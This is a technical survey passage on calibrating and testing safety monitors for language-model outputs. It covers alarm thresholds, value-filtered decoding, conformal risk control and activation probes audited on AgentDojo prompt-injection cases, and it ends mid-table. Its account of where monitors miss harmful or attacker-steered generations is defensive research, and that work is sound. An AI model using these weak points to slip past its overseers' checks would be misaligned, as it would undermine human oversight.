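Intervening when V falls below α means intervening when the text has less than an α chance of ending safe. This rule limits the false alarm rate to [α/(1 − α)]·[(1 − p)/p], which is at most α only if p is at least 1/(2 − α), or 51% for α = 5%.

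The rule can fail on riskier prompts. Suppose p = 0.3 and a single token largely determines whether the ending is safe. In 729 of 1,000 generations the value drops to 0.04, and in the other 271 a safe ending becomes certain. The rule halts all 729, including about 29 of the 300 generations that would have ended safely, which is a false-alarm rate of 9.7%.

The rule does control a different quantity, the share of its alarms that are false. That share was only 4%, and it is always below α when the value is exact. An operator who cares mostly about this share can use V < α on any prompt.

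On prompts that are nearly always safe, the same rule is more conservative than necessary. At p = 0.99 the operator could intervene at any value below 0.83 and still interrupt at most 5% of safe answers.

For a mixture of prompts, Einbinder and colleagues replace (1 − p)/p with its average over the generations that end safe. This average equals the overall share of unsafe generations divided by the overall share of safe ones, so the formula keeps the same form. However, the limit for some prompts can be much higher than the overall limit. If 90% of prompts have p = 0.99 and 10% have p = 0.3, a cut-off of 0.2 gives an overall limit of 2.1%, but a limit of 58% on the risky prompts. Someone with a legitimate question about overdoses could be interrupted far more often than the overall figure suggests. An operator who can estimate p for each prompt can avoid this by raising the alarm when S_t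 reaches 1/α, which amounts to using the last column of the table.

### A calibrated score is not enough

An operator who doesn't know V might try to estimate it from a verifier's score, usually by taking the share of past generations with the same score that ended safe. These estimates are calibrated, in the sense that 30% of texts with an estimate of 0.3 end safe. But an estimate based only on the current score ignores the earlier ones, so the martingale argument fails.

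Suppose 90% of generations end safe, and at each check the verifier gives a noisy "low" or "high". It gives "low" to 2% of safe texts and 90% of unsafe ones, independently each time. Among texts with a "low" at any given check, the safe share is

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.17,

and among texts with a "high" it is 0.99. Both readings are perfectly calibrated at every check. With a cut-off of 0.2, the formula promises a false-alarm rate of at most 2.8%. The actual rate is 2% after one check, 18% after ten and 64% after fifty.

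Unlike the calibrated reading, the true value depends on the whole history. After a "high" and then a "low", the probability of a safe ending is 0.66, not 0.17, so an exact monitor wouldn't intervene. The calibrated reading also can't be a martingale, because after a first reading of 0.17, the expected next one is 0.37. It rises because the verifier sometimes rates even a bad text "high".

Filters that carry a memory from token to token, as Kelp and some versions of PGuard do, could come closer to the true value. But confirming this requires checking calibration given everything written so far, which is difficult because no two long texts share the same history.

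### Value-filtered decoding

Einbinder and colleagues use the value to choose tokens as well as to raise alarms. Their method, value-filtered decoding, works as follows at each step:

1. The model draws a candidate token in the usual way.
2. A classifier estimates the value of the text with that token added. If the estimate is at least c, the token stays.
3. Otherwise the model draws more candidates, up to K in total, and keeps the first one that passes.
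4. If all K fail, the method falls back on the candidate with the highest estimate.

The experiments used K = 40. The model draws the other 39 candidates only after rejecting the first, so a text whose value never falls below c is exactly what the model would have written without intervention.

Without the fallback, this amounts to removing every token whose value is below c and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. Of all the ways to rule out those tokens, this one changes the model's next-token distribution the least in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

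With an exact value, the filter never lowers the probability of a safe ending. At any point the filter reaches, the value is at least c and equals the average of the possible next values, so removing those below c cannot lower that average. Einbinder and colleagues apply this argument backwards from the end of the text to show that the filtered model is at least as safe as the original on every prompt. They also show that the probability of a safe ending is at least c from any point the filter reaches. The false-alarm limit covers the text only up to the first rejected token, because after that the text is no longer what the model would have written alone.

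The main alternative is exponential reweighting, which multiplies each token's probability by e^(λV) and rescales. A larger λ favours safe tokens more strongly. Reweighting changes the odds between tokens even when all of them are fine. Suppose the model gives 60% to a token with a value of 0.95 and 40% to one with a value of 0.90. The filter with c = 0.3 leaves these probabilities unchanged, while reweighting with λ = 10 changes them to 71% and 29%.

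The two methods also respond differently to errors in the estimated values. If no estimate is off by more than η, the errors can shift at most tanh(λη/2) of the probability from some tokens to others under reweighting, which is 46% for λ = 10 and η = 0.1. They change the filter's choices only if they move a token's estimated value across the cut-off c, so they have no effect when every value is further than η from c. But when many values are close to c, a small error may remove most of the tokens the filter should have kept, so the filter can do worse than reweighting.

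### What the filter achieved

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter with Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 4 E4B on prompts from three safety datasets (HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF). They compared it with two forms of exponential reweighting (Controlled decoding and CARDS) and with ARGS, which adds a multiple of the value to each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. All the methods used the same value estimates.

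They varied the strength of each method and plotted safety against helpfulness and against similarity to the original model's answer. At comparable levels of safety, the filter's answers stayed clearly closer to the original than those of any other method, as expected, because the other methods altered every response. The filter's answers were about as helpful as the alternatives' and sometimes more helpful, though the filter had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF.

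The cut-off for these tests was set using held-out safe generations so that the filter would alter at most a fraction α of safe texts. The measured fraction followed α closely. The table gives results for HH-RLHF, where the unfiltered model was safe 84% of the time.

| α | Safe | Helpful | Left unchanged | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 64% | 1.5% |
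| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44% | 4.5% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31% | 9.5% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 13% | 68% |

Some of the lost helpfulness is intentional, because the judge counted a harmful answer as helpful if it did what the user asked.

At α = 5%, the filter made no measurable difference to safety. The result on BeaverTails was similar, at 86.5% with the filter and 86% without it. The filter gains nine or ten points on HH-RLHF only if the operator lets it alter nearly half of the safe answers.

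At the 5% limit, the filter seems to have detected most of the unsafe responses but failed to repair them. It altered about 17% of all responses, and only about 4 points of that can have been safe ones. The other 13 points or so would be about four fifths of the unsafe responses. The safety floor suggests why the repairs failed. With an exact value and 84% of generations safe, a 5% limit corresponds to a cut-off of about 0.21, so a text that passes every check is guaranteed only a 21% chance of ending safely. Halting the text at the first rejected token might have worked much better with the same alarms, provided they came before the harmful part.

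### What breaks when V is estimated

The exact value is unknown, so Einbinder and colleagues trained a small network to predict it from the model's internal activations. They sampled 16 or 24 responses to each of 5,000 prompts and used Llama-3.1-8B to label each response as safe or unsafe. When they checked 280 of these labels themselves, they agreed with 91%. The same model judged the final results, so the evaluation may count the filter as correct when it repeats Llama's labeling errors.

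The network ranked texts well, with an AUROC of about 0.95, but its probabilities were off by 0.13 to 0.20 on average. The training method may be partly responsible. Unsafe responses were rare, so the training gave them a weight of 0.7 and safe ones 0.3. On its own, this weighting multiplies the estimated odds of an unsafe ending by 7/3, so a true value of 0.37 appears as 0.2. At p = 0.9, this raises the false-alarm limit for a cut-off of 0.2 from 2.8% to 6.5%.

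This kind of error is harmless if the monitor uses S_t, because the factor of 7/3 appears in both the current and the starting odds and cancels. Errors that vary from token to token don't cancel, and they push the estimate below the cut-off on some texts whose true value never came near it. As with the noisy verifier, this is more likely in longer texts.

Einbinder and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by adding random noise to the estimates at every token. The noise level is relative to the estimate's normal variation within a text, and the figures are the percentages of safe responses.

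| Dataset and method | No noise | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, filter | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| HH-RLHF, Controlled decoding | 90.5 | 91.5 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, filter | 93.5 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Controlled decoding | 79.5 | 83.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 79.5 |
| BeaverTails, filter | 92.5 | 90.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 89.5 |
| BeaverTails, Controlled decoding | 88.5 | 88.5 | 90.5 | 90.0 | 87.0 |

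The filter was safer in 14 of the 15 comparisons, which the paper presents as evidence of robustness. But the filter was already ahead without noise, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it lost up to 8.5 points as the noise grew, while Controlled decoding ended where it began. Controlled decoding also ran at λ = 0.2, which changes the odds between any two tokens by a factor of at most 1.22 for values between 0 and 1, so errors in the values could have little effect on it.

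The table also leaves out false alarms. Noise in the estimated value makes a safe text more likely to fall below the cut-off at some point, and the extra interventions can keep the safety score high while altering more answers that were fine. The formula for c doesn't prevent this, because it holds only for the exact value. Choosing the cut-off from held-out safe generations does control false alarms even when the estimate is poor, as long as new generations resemble the held-out ones, but the estimation errors then reduce the monitor's power.

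## How is a threshold calibrated on past generations, and does it carry over to new ones?

An operator can make any score safe to check at every step, given enough past generations known to be good. They run the monitor over each generation in full, record its worst score, and choose a threshold that few of these scores cross. The false-alarm limit depends on how many good generations there are and how closely new ones resemble them.

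### One worst score per generation

Suppose low scores signal trouble. A monitor with threshold λ raises an alarm somewhere in a generation exactly when the lowest score in that generation is below λ:

s_t < λ at some step t ⇔ min(s_1, s_2, …) < λ.

Whether a 2,000-token text triggers a false alarm therefore depends only on its lowest score. More checks lower that minimum in past generations as well as new ones, so a threshold based on past minimums already allows for them. The scores may depend on each other in any way, and the argument does not require a martingale. *E-valuator* proves the resulting limit on false alarms for text of any length and any score that a monitor computes from the text so far.

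The operator can also use this procedure to find scores that are too noisy to check often. With the noisy verifier from the earlier example, they would see that most past safe texts get at least one "low" over 50 checks, so an alarm on every "low" would be useless.

The operator has to record scores at least as often as the deployed monitor will check them. If they calibrate on every token, the monitor can check any subset of tokens, because skipping some never lowers the minimum score. The limit no longer holds if they calibrate on every tenth token and the monitor then checks every token.

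The limit also holds only for the mix of text lengths in the calibration set. Suppose half of all good texts have 100 tokens and half have 2,000, and each token has an independent 0.005% chance of a false alarm. The false-alarm rate is then 5% overall, but 0.5% for short texts and 9.5% for long ones. If users start asking only for long texts, the rate rises to 9.5%. An e-process with a correct null keeps the false-alarm rate within its limit at every length.

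### Two rules for 200 good generations

The highest threshold that flags at most 10 of 200 good generations is the obvious choice for a 5% target, but its true error rate can be above 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this kind of rule on 1,000 simulated datasets, and only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true error rate below the target. Cross-validation did no better.

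Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule that meets the target on average. For false alarms, it permits k of the n calibration generations to trigger the monitor, where k is the largest number with

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 treats the next generation as a false alarm. With n = 200, k = 9 gives 10/201 = 4.98% and k = 10 gives 11/201 = 5.47%, so the rule permits nine false alarms.

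The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that old and new generations are interchangeable. With k = 9, the threshold is the tenth-lowest of the 200 minimums. A new good generation triggers an alarm only if its minimum is among the ten lowest of all 201. Each of the 201 is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability of a false alarm is 10/201.

That probability is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. The operator has only one, and its threshold may be too high, so that more than 5% of good generations trigger a false alarm. This happens if fewer than ten of the 200 calibration generations come from the worst-scoring 5% of all good generations, which has a 45% chance. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives a similar chance, 48%, for 500 examples and a 10% target. For about 95% of calibration sets of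 200, the true false-alarm rate will be between 2.4% and 8.4%. A larger calibration set reduces how far the rate is likely to exceed the target but hardly changes the chance that it does.

The order-statistic rule, which Tong and colleagues developed for classifiers, limits that chance to a chosen level δ. It permits the largest k for which

P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k) ≤ δ.

With n = 200 and α = δ = 5%, this probability is 2.6% for k = 4 and 6.2% for k = 5, so the rule permits four. Schirmer and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, a more general upper confidence bound that would permit only three here. The table assumes independent generations and scores without ties.

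| Rule, for n = 200 and a 5% target | Calibration false alarms permitted | Average true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the observed rate to 5% | 10 | 5.5% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 4.98% | 45% |
| Order-statistic rule, δ = 5% | 4 | 2.5% | 2.6% |

The order-statistic rule suits an operator who will keep one threshold for months, because a bad draw of the calibration set would affect every generation in that period. Conformal risk control suits one who calibrates many monitors and cares about their overall false-alarm rate. The two rules converge as the calibration set grows. At 2,000 good generations, the order-statistic rule permits about 83 calibration false alarms, for an average false-alarm rate of 4.2%.

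*E-valuator* also derives a limit on the average false-alarm rate from the order-statistic rule by adding α and δ. For a 5% total, its experiments use α = 4.5% and δ = 0.5%, which permits only one false alarm in 200 generations. Conformal risk control permits nine for the same average limit, so the order-statistic rule sets a stricter threshold than that limit requires.

### Conditions on the score and the data

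Conformal risk control requires that raising the threshold λ never reduces the loss. False alarms meet this condition because a higher λ never flags fewer good texts. The share of tasks that end badly after an intervention might not meet it, since a slightly higher λ could rescue some tasks and ruin others. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the error can be almost as large as the maximum possible loss. They fix this by replacing the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any lower one.

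The operator must also fix the score before choosing the threshold. If they train a verifier on the good generations used to set the threshold, it will probably score those generations better than new ones, and the threshold will be too high. *E-valuator* therefore splits its labelled data, fitting the score on one part and the threshold on the other.

Ties matter when a verifier gives rounded scores. If 30 of the 200 good generations have a minimum score of exactly 0.1 and the threshold is 0.1, an alarm at "0.1 or below" interrupts at least 15% of them. An alarm only at scores strictly below 0.1 keeps the guarantee but detects fewer bad generations.

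Labelling errors can make the monitor raise too few alarms. If five of the 200 generations labelled good are actually bad and have the five lowest minimums, they account for all the false alarms the order-statistic rule allows. The threshold is then so low that the monitor misses many bad generations.

### The smallest usable calibration set

The most cautious threshold that can still trigger an alarm is the lowest score in the whole calibration set, which flags none of the calibration generations. Suppose a threshold's true false-alarm rate is above α. Each good generation then stays silent with probability below 1 − α, and all n stay silent with probability below (1 − α)^n. To keep the chance of being misled in this way at or below δ, the operator needs (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or

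n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For α = δ = 5%, ln δ / ln(1 − α) = 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, so the operator needs 59 good generations. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives the same formula for classifiers. Conformal risk control needs only n ≥ 1/α − 1, which is 19 for the same α.

| False-alarm limit α | Order-statistic rule, δ = 5% | Conformal risk control |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
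| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |

With fewer than 59 good generations, no threshold that could trigger an alarm satisfies the rule. Having exactly 59 doesn't guarantee any power to detect bad texts, because a single unusual text then sets the threshold, and its lowest score may be below that of most bad texts.

### An audit of activation monitors

Gao applied the order-statistic rule to activation monitors, which read a model's internal state and not just its text. One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. The monitors predicted, when the agent, Qwen2.5-7B, was about to respond to that data, whether it would carry out the attacker's goal.

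Gao ran each case ten times and treated the ten attempts as one unit, as if the system might retry a task. A case counted as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts triggered the monitor, and as a detection if any of its unsafe attempts did. Cases with both kinds of attempt counted towards both rates. The calibration set had 100 cases with a safe attempt, so the rule allowed one false alarm at the 5% setting and four at the 10% setting.

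In the test set, 75 cases had at least one safe attempt and 38 had at least one unsafe attempt.

| Monitor | False alarms, 5% setting | Caught, 5% setting | False alarms, 10% setting | Caught, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text only | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Activations at the last token | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
| Text and last-token activations | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
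| Activations averaged over tokens | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |

The averaged probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. Both results are possible because the threshold for a low false-alarm limit depends almost entirely on the few safe cases that score as riskiest, and these have little effect on AUROC. For example, if 5% of safe cases score as riskier than every unsafe case and the rest score as safer than all of them, the AUROC is 0.95, but a monitor limited to 4% false alarms catches no unsafe cases.

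The other three monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0% at the 10% setting. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the last-token probe would have had only a 0.17% chance of 14 or more false alarms. That figure already allows for bad luck in the calibration draw, so such luck is unlikely to be the explanation. The two sets used different user tasks, and the safe attempts in the test set seem to have looked more suspicious.

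Before the experiment, Gao set a minimum of 40 unsafe test cases. The test had only 38, so the audit labels the AgentDojo evidence insufficient. The two missing cases hardly affect the result for the averaged probe, which detected none of the 38. If the cases are independent, that result would be unlikely with a true detection rate above about 9%. A bigger limitation is that the test covered only one attack, one agent model and four groups of tasks.

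The choice of unit also affected the results. When Gao counted only the first attempt at each case and recalibrated, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% setting. This analysis came after the main results and is very small, but it suggests the ten-attempt figures don't apply to a system that runs each task once.

On ST-WebAgentBench, which tests web agents in a customer-management program, the activation probe had an AUROC of 0.87. The calibration set contained only 23 independent good units, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao rightly doesn't count the absence of false alarms as a success. Collecting more scores from the same tasks wouldn't have helped, because scores from one task are not independent. Conformal risk control could have set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate with 23 units, but with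 a 31% chance that the true rate was above 5%.

Activation monitors did better in the other two tasks. At the 5% setting, adding activations to a text-based monitor raised the share of high-stakes requests it caught from 38% to 64%, and the share of upcoming refusals from 61% to 72%. Both combined monitors had false-alarm rates below 3%. So the audit shows only that a high AUROC is weak evidence that an alarm will work, not that activation monitors fail in general.

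### When new generations differ from old ones

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its false-alarm rate on other kinds of harmless traffic. It warns that hand-picked instruction datasets can differ greatly from what real users type.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports that the calibrated threshold of a text-similarity guardrail carried over poorly to new material. The threshold flagged none of 192 harmless calibration replies from either of two models, Luna and Sol. On new request templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of Luna's harmless replies and 35.9% of Sol's. If the calibration replies were independent, the true rate of false alarms on similar replies was probably below 1.6%, so most of the increase must come from the new material. But replies that share a template are not fully independent, and the experiment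 can't separate the effect of the templates from that of the formats.

When new text differs from the calibration text, a monitor's ability to rank cases often holds up better than its threshold. *SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, by measuring how often the model accepts tokens proposed by a smaller draft model. The normal acceptance rate differs between chat, maths, code and summarisation, so a threshold calibrated on one can be badly wrong for another. Within each kind of text the signal remained useful, with an AUROC of 0.87 for summarisation and at least 0.96 for the other three. An operator could therefore keep the same score and calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of text.

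Setting a separate threshold for each kind of text requires more data. At a 5% limit, each threshold needs 59 good generations, so ten kinds of text need 590. But a single threshold can have a low false-alarm rate overall and a much higher one for some groups. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the text monitor's false-alarm rate at the 5% setting was 2.7% overall and 14.3% on tasks involving Slack, a workplace chat program.

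Updates to the model can cause a shift even if users don't change. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models and tested them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Compressing the model's weights lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 2% of cases, while LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, did so in 43%. Realigning the new activations with the old ones, which requires no labels, repaired all 111 failing cases that Duan tried. An operator should still measure the false-alarm rate again after such a repair, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

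*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a routine from security software in which developers refit the detector's calibration at each model release, using the new model's scores for harmless inputs.

If the operator knows exactly how the traffic has changed, they can reweight the old generations instead of collecting new ones. Suppose the calibration set is half code and half medical text, but deployment is 20% code and 80% medical text. Each code generation then gets a weight of 0.4 and each medical one a weight of 1.6. Hultberg and colleagues prove that a version of this works when the weights are known, and leave the case of wrong weights as an open problem. Reweighting can't help with kinds of text missing from the calibration set.

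### Rechecking the threshold as labels arrive

An operator who keeps collecting good generations will want to update the threshold, but this brings back the problem of repeated looks. The order-statistic rule limits the chance of a bad threshold to δ only at a single sample size. Hultberg and colleagues prove that if an operator reapplies a rule of this kind after every new example, the true error rate will exceed its target infinitely often.

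The correction adds a safety margin that holds at every sample size at once. For a 5% false-alarm limit with δ = 5%, the monitor can't raise an alarm until it has 138 good generations, compared with 59 for a single calibration. With 200 good generations, the correction allows no false alarms in the calibration data, and with 2,000 it allows 63 instead of about 83. The margin accounts for sampling error as the dataset grows, but not for changes in the traffic.

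An e-process can detect such a change if each bet is on a whole generation rather than a chunk. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that a deployed threshold still meets its error limit. For false alarms, the gambler can score each good generation as 1 if the monitor flagged it and 0 otherwise, then use the earlier bet for scores between 0 and 1, with α as the healthy level. The operator withdraws the threshold when the wealth reaches 1/δ. By Ville's inequality, the chance of withdrawing a threshold that has met its error limit throughout is at most δ. The test doesn't need a model of the shift.

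On AgentDojo, the last-token probe had a false-alarm rate of 18.7% against a limit of 10%. In a betting test of that limit, the best bet multiplies the wealth by 1.87 after a false alarm and by 0.90 after a good case with no alarm. Log wealth then grows by an average of 0.034 nats per good case, so reaching a wealth of 20 would take roughly 90 good cases. If a threshold meant for 5% had the 36% false-alarm rate found for Sol, it would take about seven.

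Labels are hard to get because once the monitor halts a text, nobody can observe whether it would have ended well. A simple solution is to choose a random share of generations in advance and let the monitor record its alarms on them without intervening. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reduces the need for human labels by combining a small number of them with labels from another language model. In a question-answering test, this shortened the average time to detect a shift and kept false alarms below the 15% target.

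The guarantee of Timans and colleagues covers each threshold separately. An operator who tests 20 candidate thresholds and always switches to the one that currently looks best needs to correct for all 20, for example by dividing δ by 20.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) includes such a correction and reverses the burden of proof. Its method decides whether to release or withhold each finished answer from a specialist model, such as a hospital's medical assistant. A fixed automatic check then determines whether the answer was acceptable. For each of 15 confidence thresholds, the null hypothesis is that the threshold lets through too many failures. The gambler gains when an answer that meets the threshold passes the check and loses when one fails. The system uses the most permissive threshold for which the null hypothesis has been rejected.

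The method limits the share of released answers that fail, not the false-alarm rate. The same design would work for false alarms if it counted interruptions among good generations instead of failures among released answers. The theoretical limit on the failure share is α plus a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers, and it assumes that the traffic drifts only slowly between restarts of the test.

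Khosravi and Huo also tested the method on 160 streams, using 16 arrangements designed to make the order as difficult as possible. With their method, the failure rate never exceeded the limit, whereas with fixed thresholds from conformal risk control it did in 36 streams. But in 9 of the 16 arrangements, their method released no answers, which contradicts the abstract's statement that it released answers in every setting.

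Releasing nothing is a safe default because a withheld answer can't harm anyone. But a monitor that had to certify its thresholds against false alarms would raise no alarm by default, so it would let every bad generation through until it had enough evidence to certify a threshold.

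## Does a sequential test catch more than a calibrated threshold?

The order-statistic rule limits false alarms for any score that a monitor can compute from the text so far, so an operator can apply it to the verifier's latest score or to a running measure of evidence that combines all the scores. Both monitors have the same false-alarm limit, so the second is worth its added complexity only if it catches more bad generations or catches them sooner. Two recent papers disagree on whether it does. *E-valuator* (December 2025, revised May 2026) reports that accumulated evidence does both, while Schirmer and colleagues found in July 2026 that a single calibrated threshold catches about as many bad generations and raises its alarms earlier.

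### Estimating the ratio

The e-valuator method is for agents and step-by-step reasoners whose work a verifier scores after every step. Its null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer, and its measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio

M_t = p(first t scores | the run fails) / p(first t scores | the run succeeds).

With the true probabilities, this would be a test martingale and the fastest-growing bet. Nobody knows those probabilities, so the operator estimates the ratio from past runs:

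1. Collect finished runs with known outcomes, have the verifier score every step, and split the runs at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, train a separate classifier for each step t. It takes the first t scores and estimates g_t, the probability that the run will succeed. The experiments used logistic regression.
3. Convert that probability into a ratio, M_t = [(1 − g_t)/g_t] · [π/(1 − π)], where π is the overall share of runs that succeed.
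4. On the second half, choose a threshold for M_t.
5. On a new run, raise the alarm the first time M_t exceeds the threshold.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 57% of its tasks, and after three scores the classifier estimates that this run has a 40% chance of success. Then M_3 = (0.6/0.4) × (0.57/0.43) = 2.0, so these scores are about twice as likely in a failed run as in a successful one.

Because each classifier takes the whole sequence of scores, it can detect a slow decline that never reaches an alarming level. It can also use the length of the run, because the classifier for step 10 trains only on runs that reach that step, while π covers all runs. If 60% of failed runs and 30% of successful ones reach step 10, a run that gets there has a ratio of 2 even if its scores are uninformative.

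### Why the estimated ratio needs a calibrated threshold

If the ratios were exact, the operator could set the threshold at 1/α using Ville's inequality and would not need the second half of the data. The inequality is not guaranteed to hold for an estimated ratio, because the ratio's expected next value in a successful run may not equal its current value.

In the flagged-chunk example, suppose the operator estimates the healthy flag rate from 100 chunks and gets 3% instead of the true 5%. A flag then multiplies the wealth by 0.30/0.03 = 10, and an unflagged chunk multiplies it by 0.70/0.97 = 0.72. In healthy text the average factor is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.72 = 1.19, so the wealth grows on average even when nothing is wrong. With a threshold of 100, the false-alarm rate reaches 1.9% by chunk 20, nearly twice the permitted 1%.

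The operator can fix this without a better estimate by running the same faulty bet on past healthy texts, recording the highest wealth it reaches in each, and calibrating the threshold on those values. For texts of 20 chunks, raising the threshold from 100 to 200 lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.9%.

E-valuator uses the same fix. It takes the e-process as its statistic and gets its validity from the calibrated threshold, so a badly estimated ratio reduces power without breaking the false-alarm limit. But this means e-valuator is no better protected against changes in the traffic than a plain threshold is.

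The sequential test also needs more labels than a plain threshold. With the default settings of the *E-valuator* software package and a 5% limit, the monitor can't raise an alarm unless the second half of the data contains at least 116 successful runs. If the agent succeeds 57% of the time, that takes about 410 labelled runs in total. A plain threshold with the same settings needs about half as many, because it has no classifiers to train.

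### Results on six datasets

The experiments covered two tool-using agents, Aviary and OctoTools, and one reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 4. Every verifier was fairly weak. The AUROC figures below are averages over all steps, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Dataset | Agent | Verifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | OctoTools | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.70 |
| MATH | Claude Sonnet 4 | Process reward model | 0.69 |
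| HotpotQA | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.65 |
| AIME | Claude Sonnet 4 | Process reward model | 0.62 |
| GSM8K | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.60 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed exam questions) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Process reward model | 0.59 |

For its main results, *E-valuator* used 20% of the runs for calibration and the rest for testing, and averaged over 50 random splits. The first of its four baselines, the raw verifier, raises an alarm when its score falls below α. The second does the same after adjusting the scores to match observed success rates. Neither guarantees a false-alarm rate below α. The third is the plain calibrated threshold, which uses the order-statistic rule to set a cutoff on the raw score.

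The fourth baseline, randomized Ville, uses the estimated ratio with a threshold of 1/α at every step but the last. At the last step it draws a random number Z between 0 and 1 and raises the alarm if M_t is at least Z/α. A final ratio below 1/α therefore triggers an alarm with probability α·M_t, which uses some of the false-alarm allowance that would otherwise go unused. The total false-alarm rate stays within α when the ratios are exact, but with estimated ratios it exceeded α on four of the six datasets.

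On HotpotQA, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, the results were:

| Monitor | Power | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Randomized Ville | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Raw verifier, alarm below 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Calibrated threshold on the raw score | 0.36 | 0.12 |

E-valuator caught more than twice as many failed runs as the calibrated threshold, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the threshold was allowed a 40% false alarm rate and had only 12%. With 200 successful calibration runs and no tied scores, its rate would average about 30%. Ties probably explain the lower rate. On HotpotQA, the verifier is a language model that writes its probability as text, and language models tend to write round numbers, so many runs probably shared the same lowest score.

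The raw verifier and the calibrated threshold apply different cut-offs to the same score, so an operator could match e-valuator's 31% false-alarm rate by using the looser cut-off on a random 40% of runs and the stricter one on the rest. That would give a power of 0.55, so at the same false-alarm rate e-valuator's advantage is at most 23 points, not 42. Randomized Ville, which uses the estimated ratio, caught 84% of failed runs with 41% false alarms. The raw verifier caught the same share with 60% false alarms, so combining the scores clearly helped on this dataset.

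According to the paper, e-valuator had the highest power of any method that stayed within its limit, on every dataset and at every α, though the calibrated threshold tied with it on some datasets. But a 40% limit is very loose, and few operators would accept a monitor that stops nearly a third of successful runs.

### Steps and tokens saved on MATH

On MATH with α = 30%, e-valuator took an average of 5.5 steps to reject a failed run, while every baseline took at least 6.8. Stopping early also reduced e-valuator's token use to 84% of the original, while its accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. The raw, recalibrated and calibrated-threshold monitors needed more than 98% of the original tokens for similar accuracy.

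E-valuator was only about one point more accurate than random skipping would be for the same number of tokens. An operator who skipped a random 16% of the problems would also use 84% of the tokens and would keep 84% of the correct answers, for an accuracy of 48%. The other monitors did worse than random skipping because many of their alarms came late. An alarm near the end of a successful run discards a correct answer and saves almost no tokens. On its best dataset, e-valuator did much better, keeping 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

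Many of the alarms on MATH came after the first step, when there was only one score and nothing to accumulate. A threshold on M_1 is then just a threshold on the first score. E-valuator's advantage at this step comes from having a different cut-off for each step. Suppose nearly all successful runs start with a score above 0.8 but often dip to 0.5 later. A first score of 0.7 is then a bad sign, but a single threshold for all steps has to be below 0.5 to avoid flagging successful runs that dip later, so it doesn't flag the 0.7.

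A much simpler monitor could also exploit this by converting each score to its percentile among successful runs at the same step and applying one calibrated threshold to the percentiles. Schirmer and colleagues suggest per-step thresholds as future work. Neither paper includes such a monitor as a baseline, so nobody knows how much of e-valuator's gain it would achieve.

### The plain threshold on maths and harmful text

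Schirmer and colleagues compared four monitors on the same scores. Two put a single threshold on the latest score, one calibrated with conformal risk control and the other with the stricter Hoeffding–Bentkus bound. The other two were versions of e-valuator, one with Ville's threshold of 1/α and one with a calibrated threshold.

For the maths test, the generators were Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the MATH problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. The verifier was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model. The harmful-text tests used two datasets. For FineHarm, the verifier was the 1.5-billion-parameter Streaming Content Monitor. For Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people tried to get a model to misbehave, it was Llama Guard.

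| Test | Highest power among monitors that kept their limit | Earliest alarms on caught runs |
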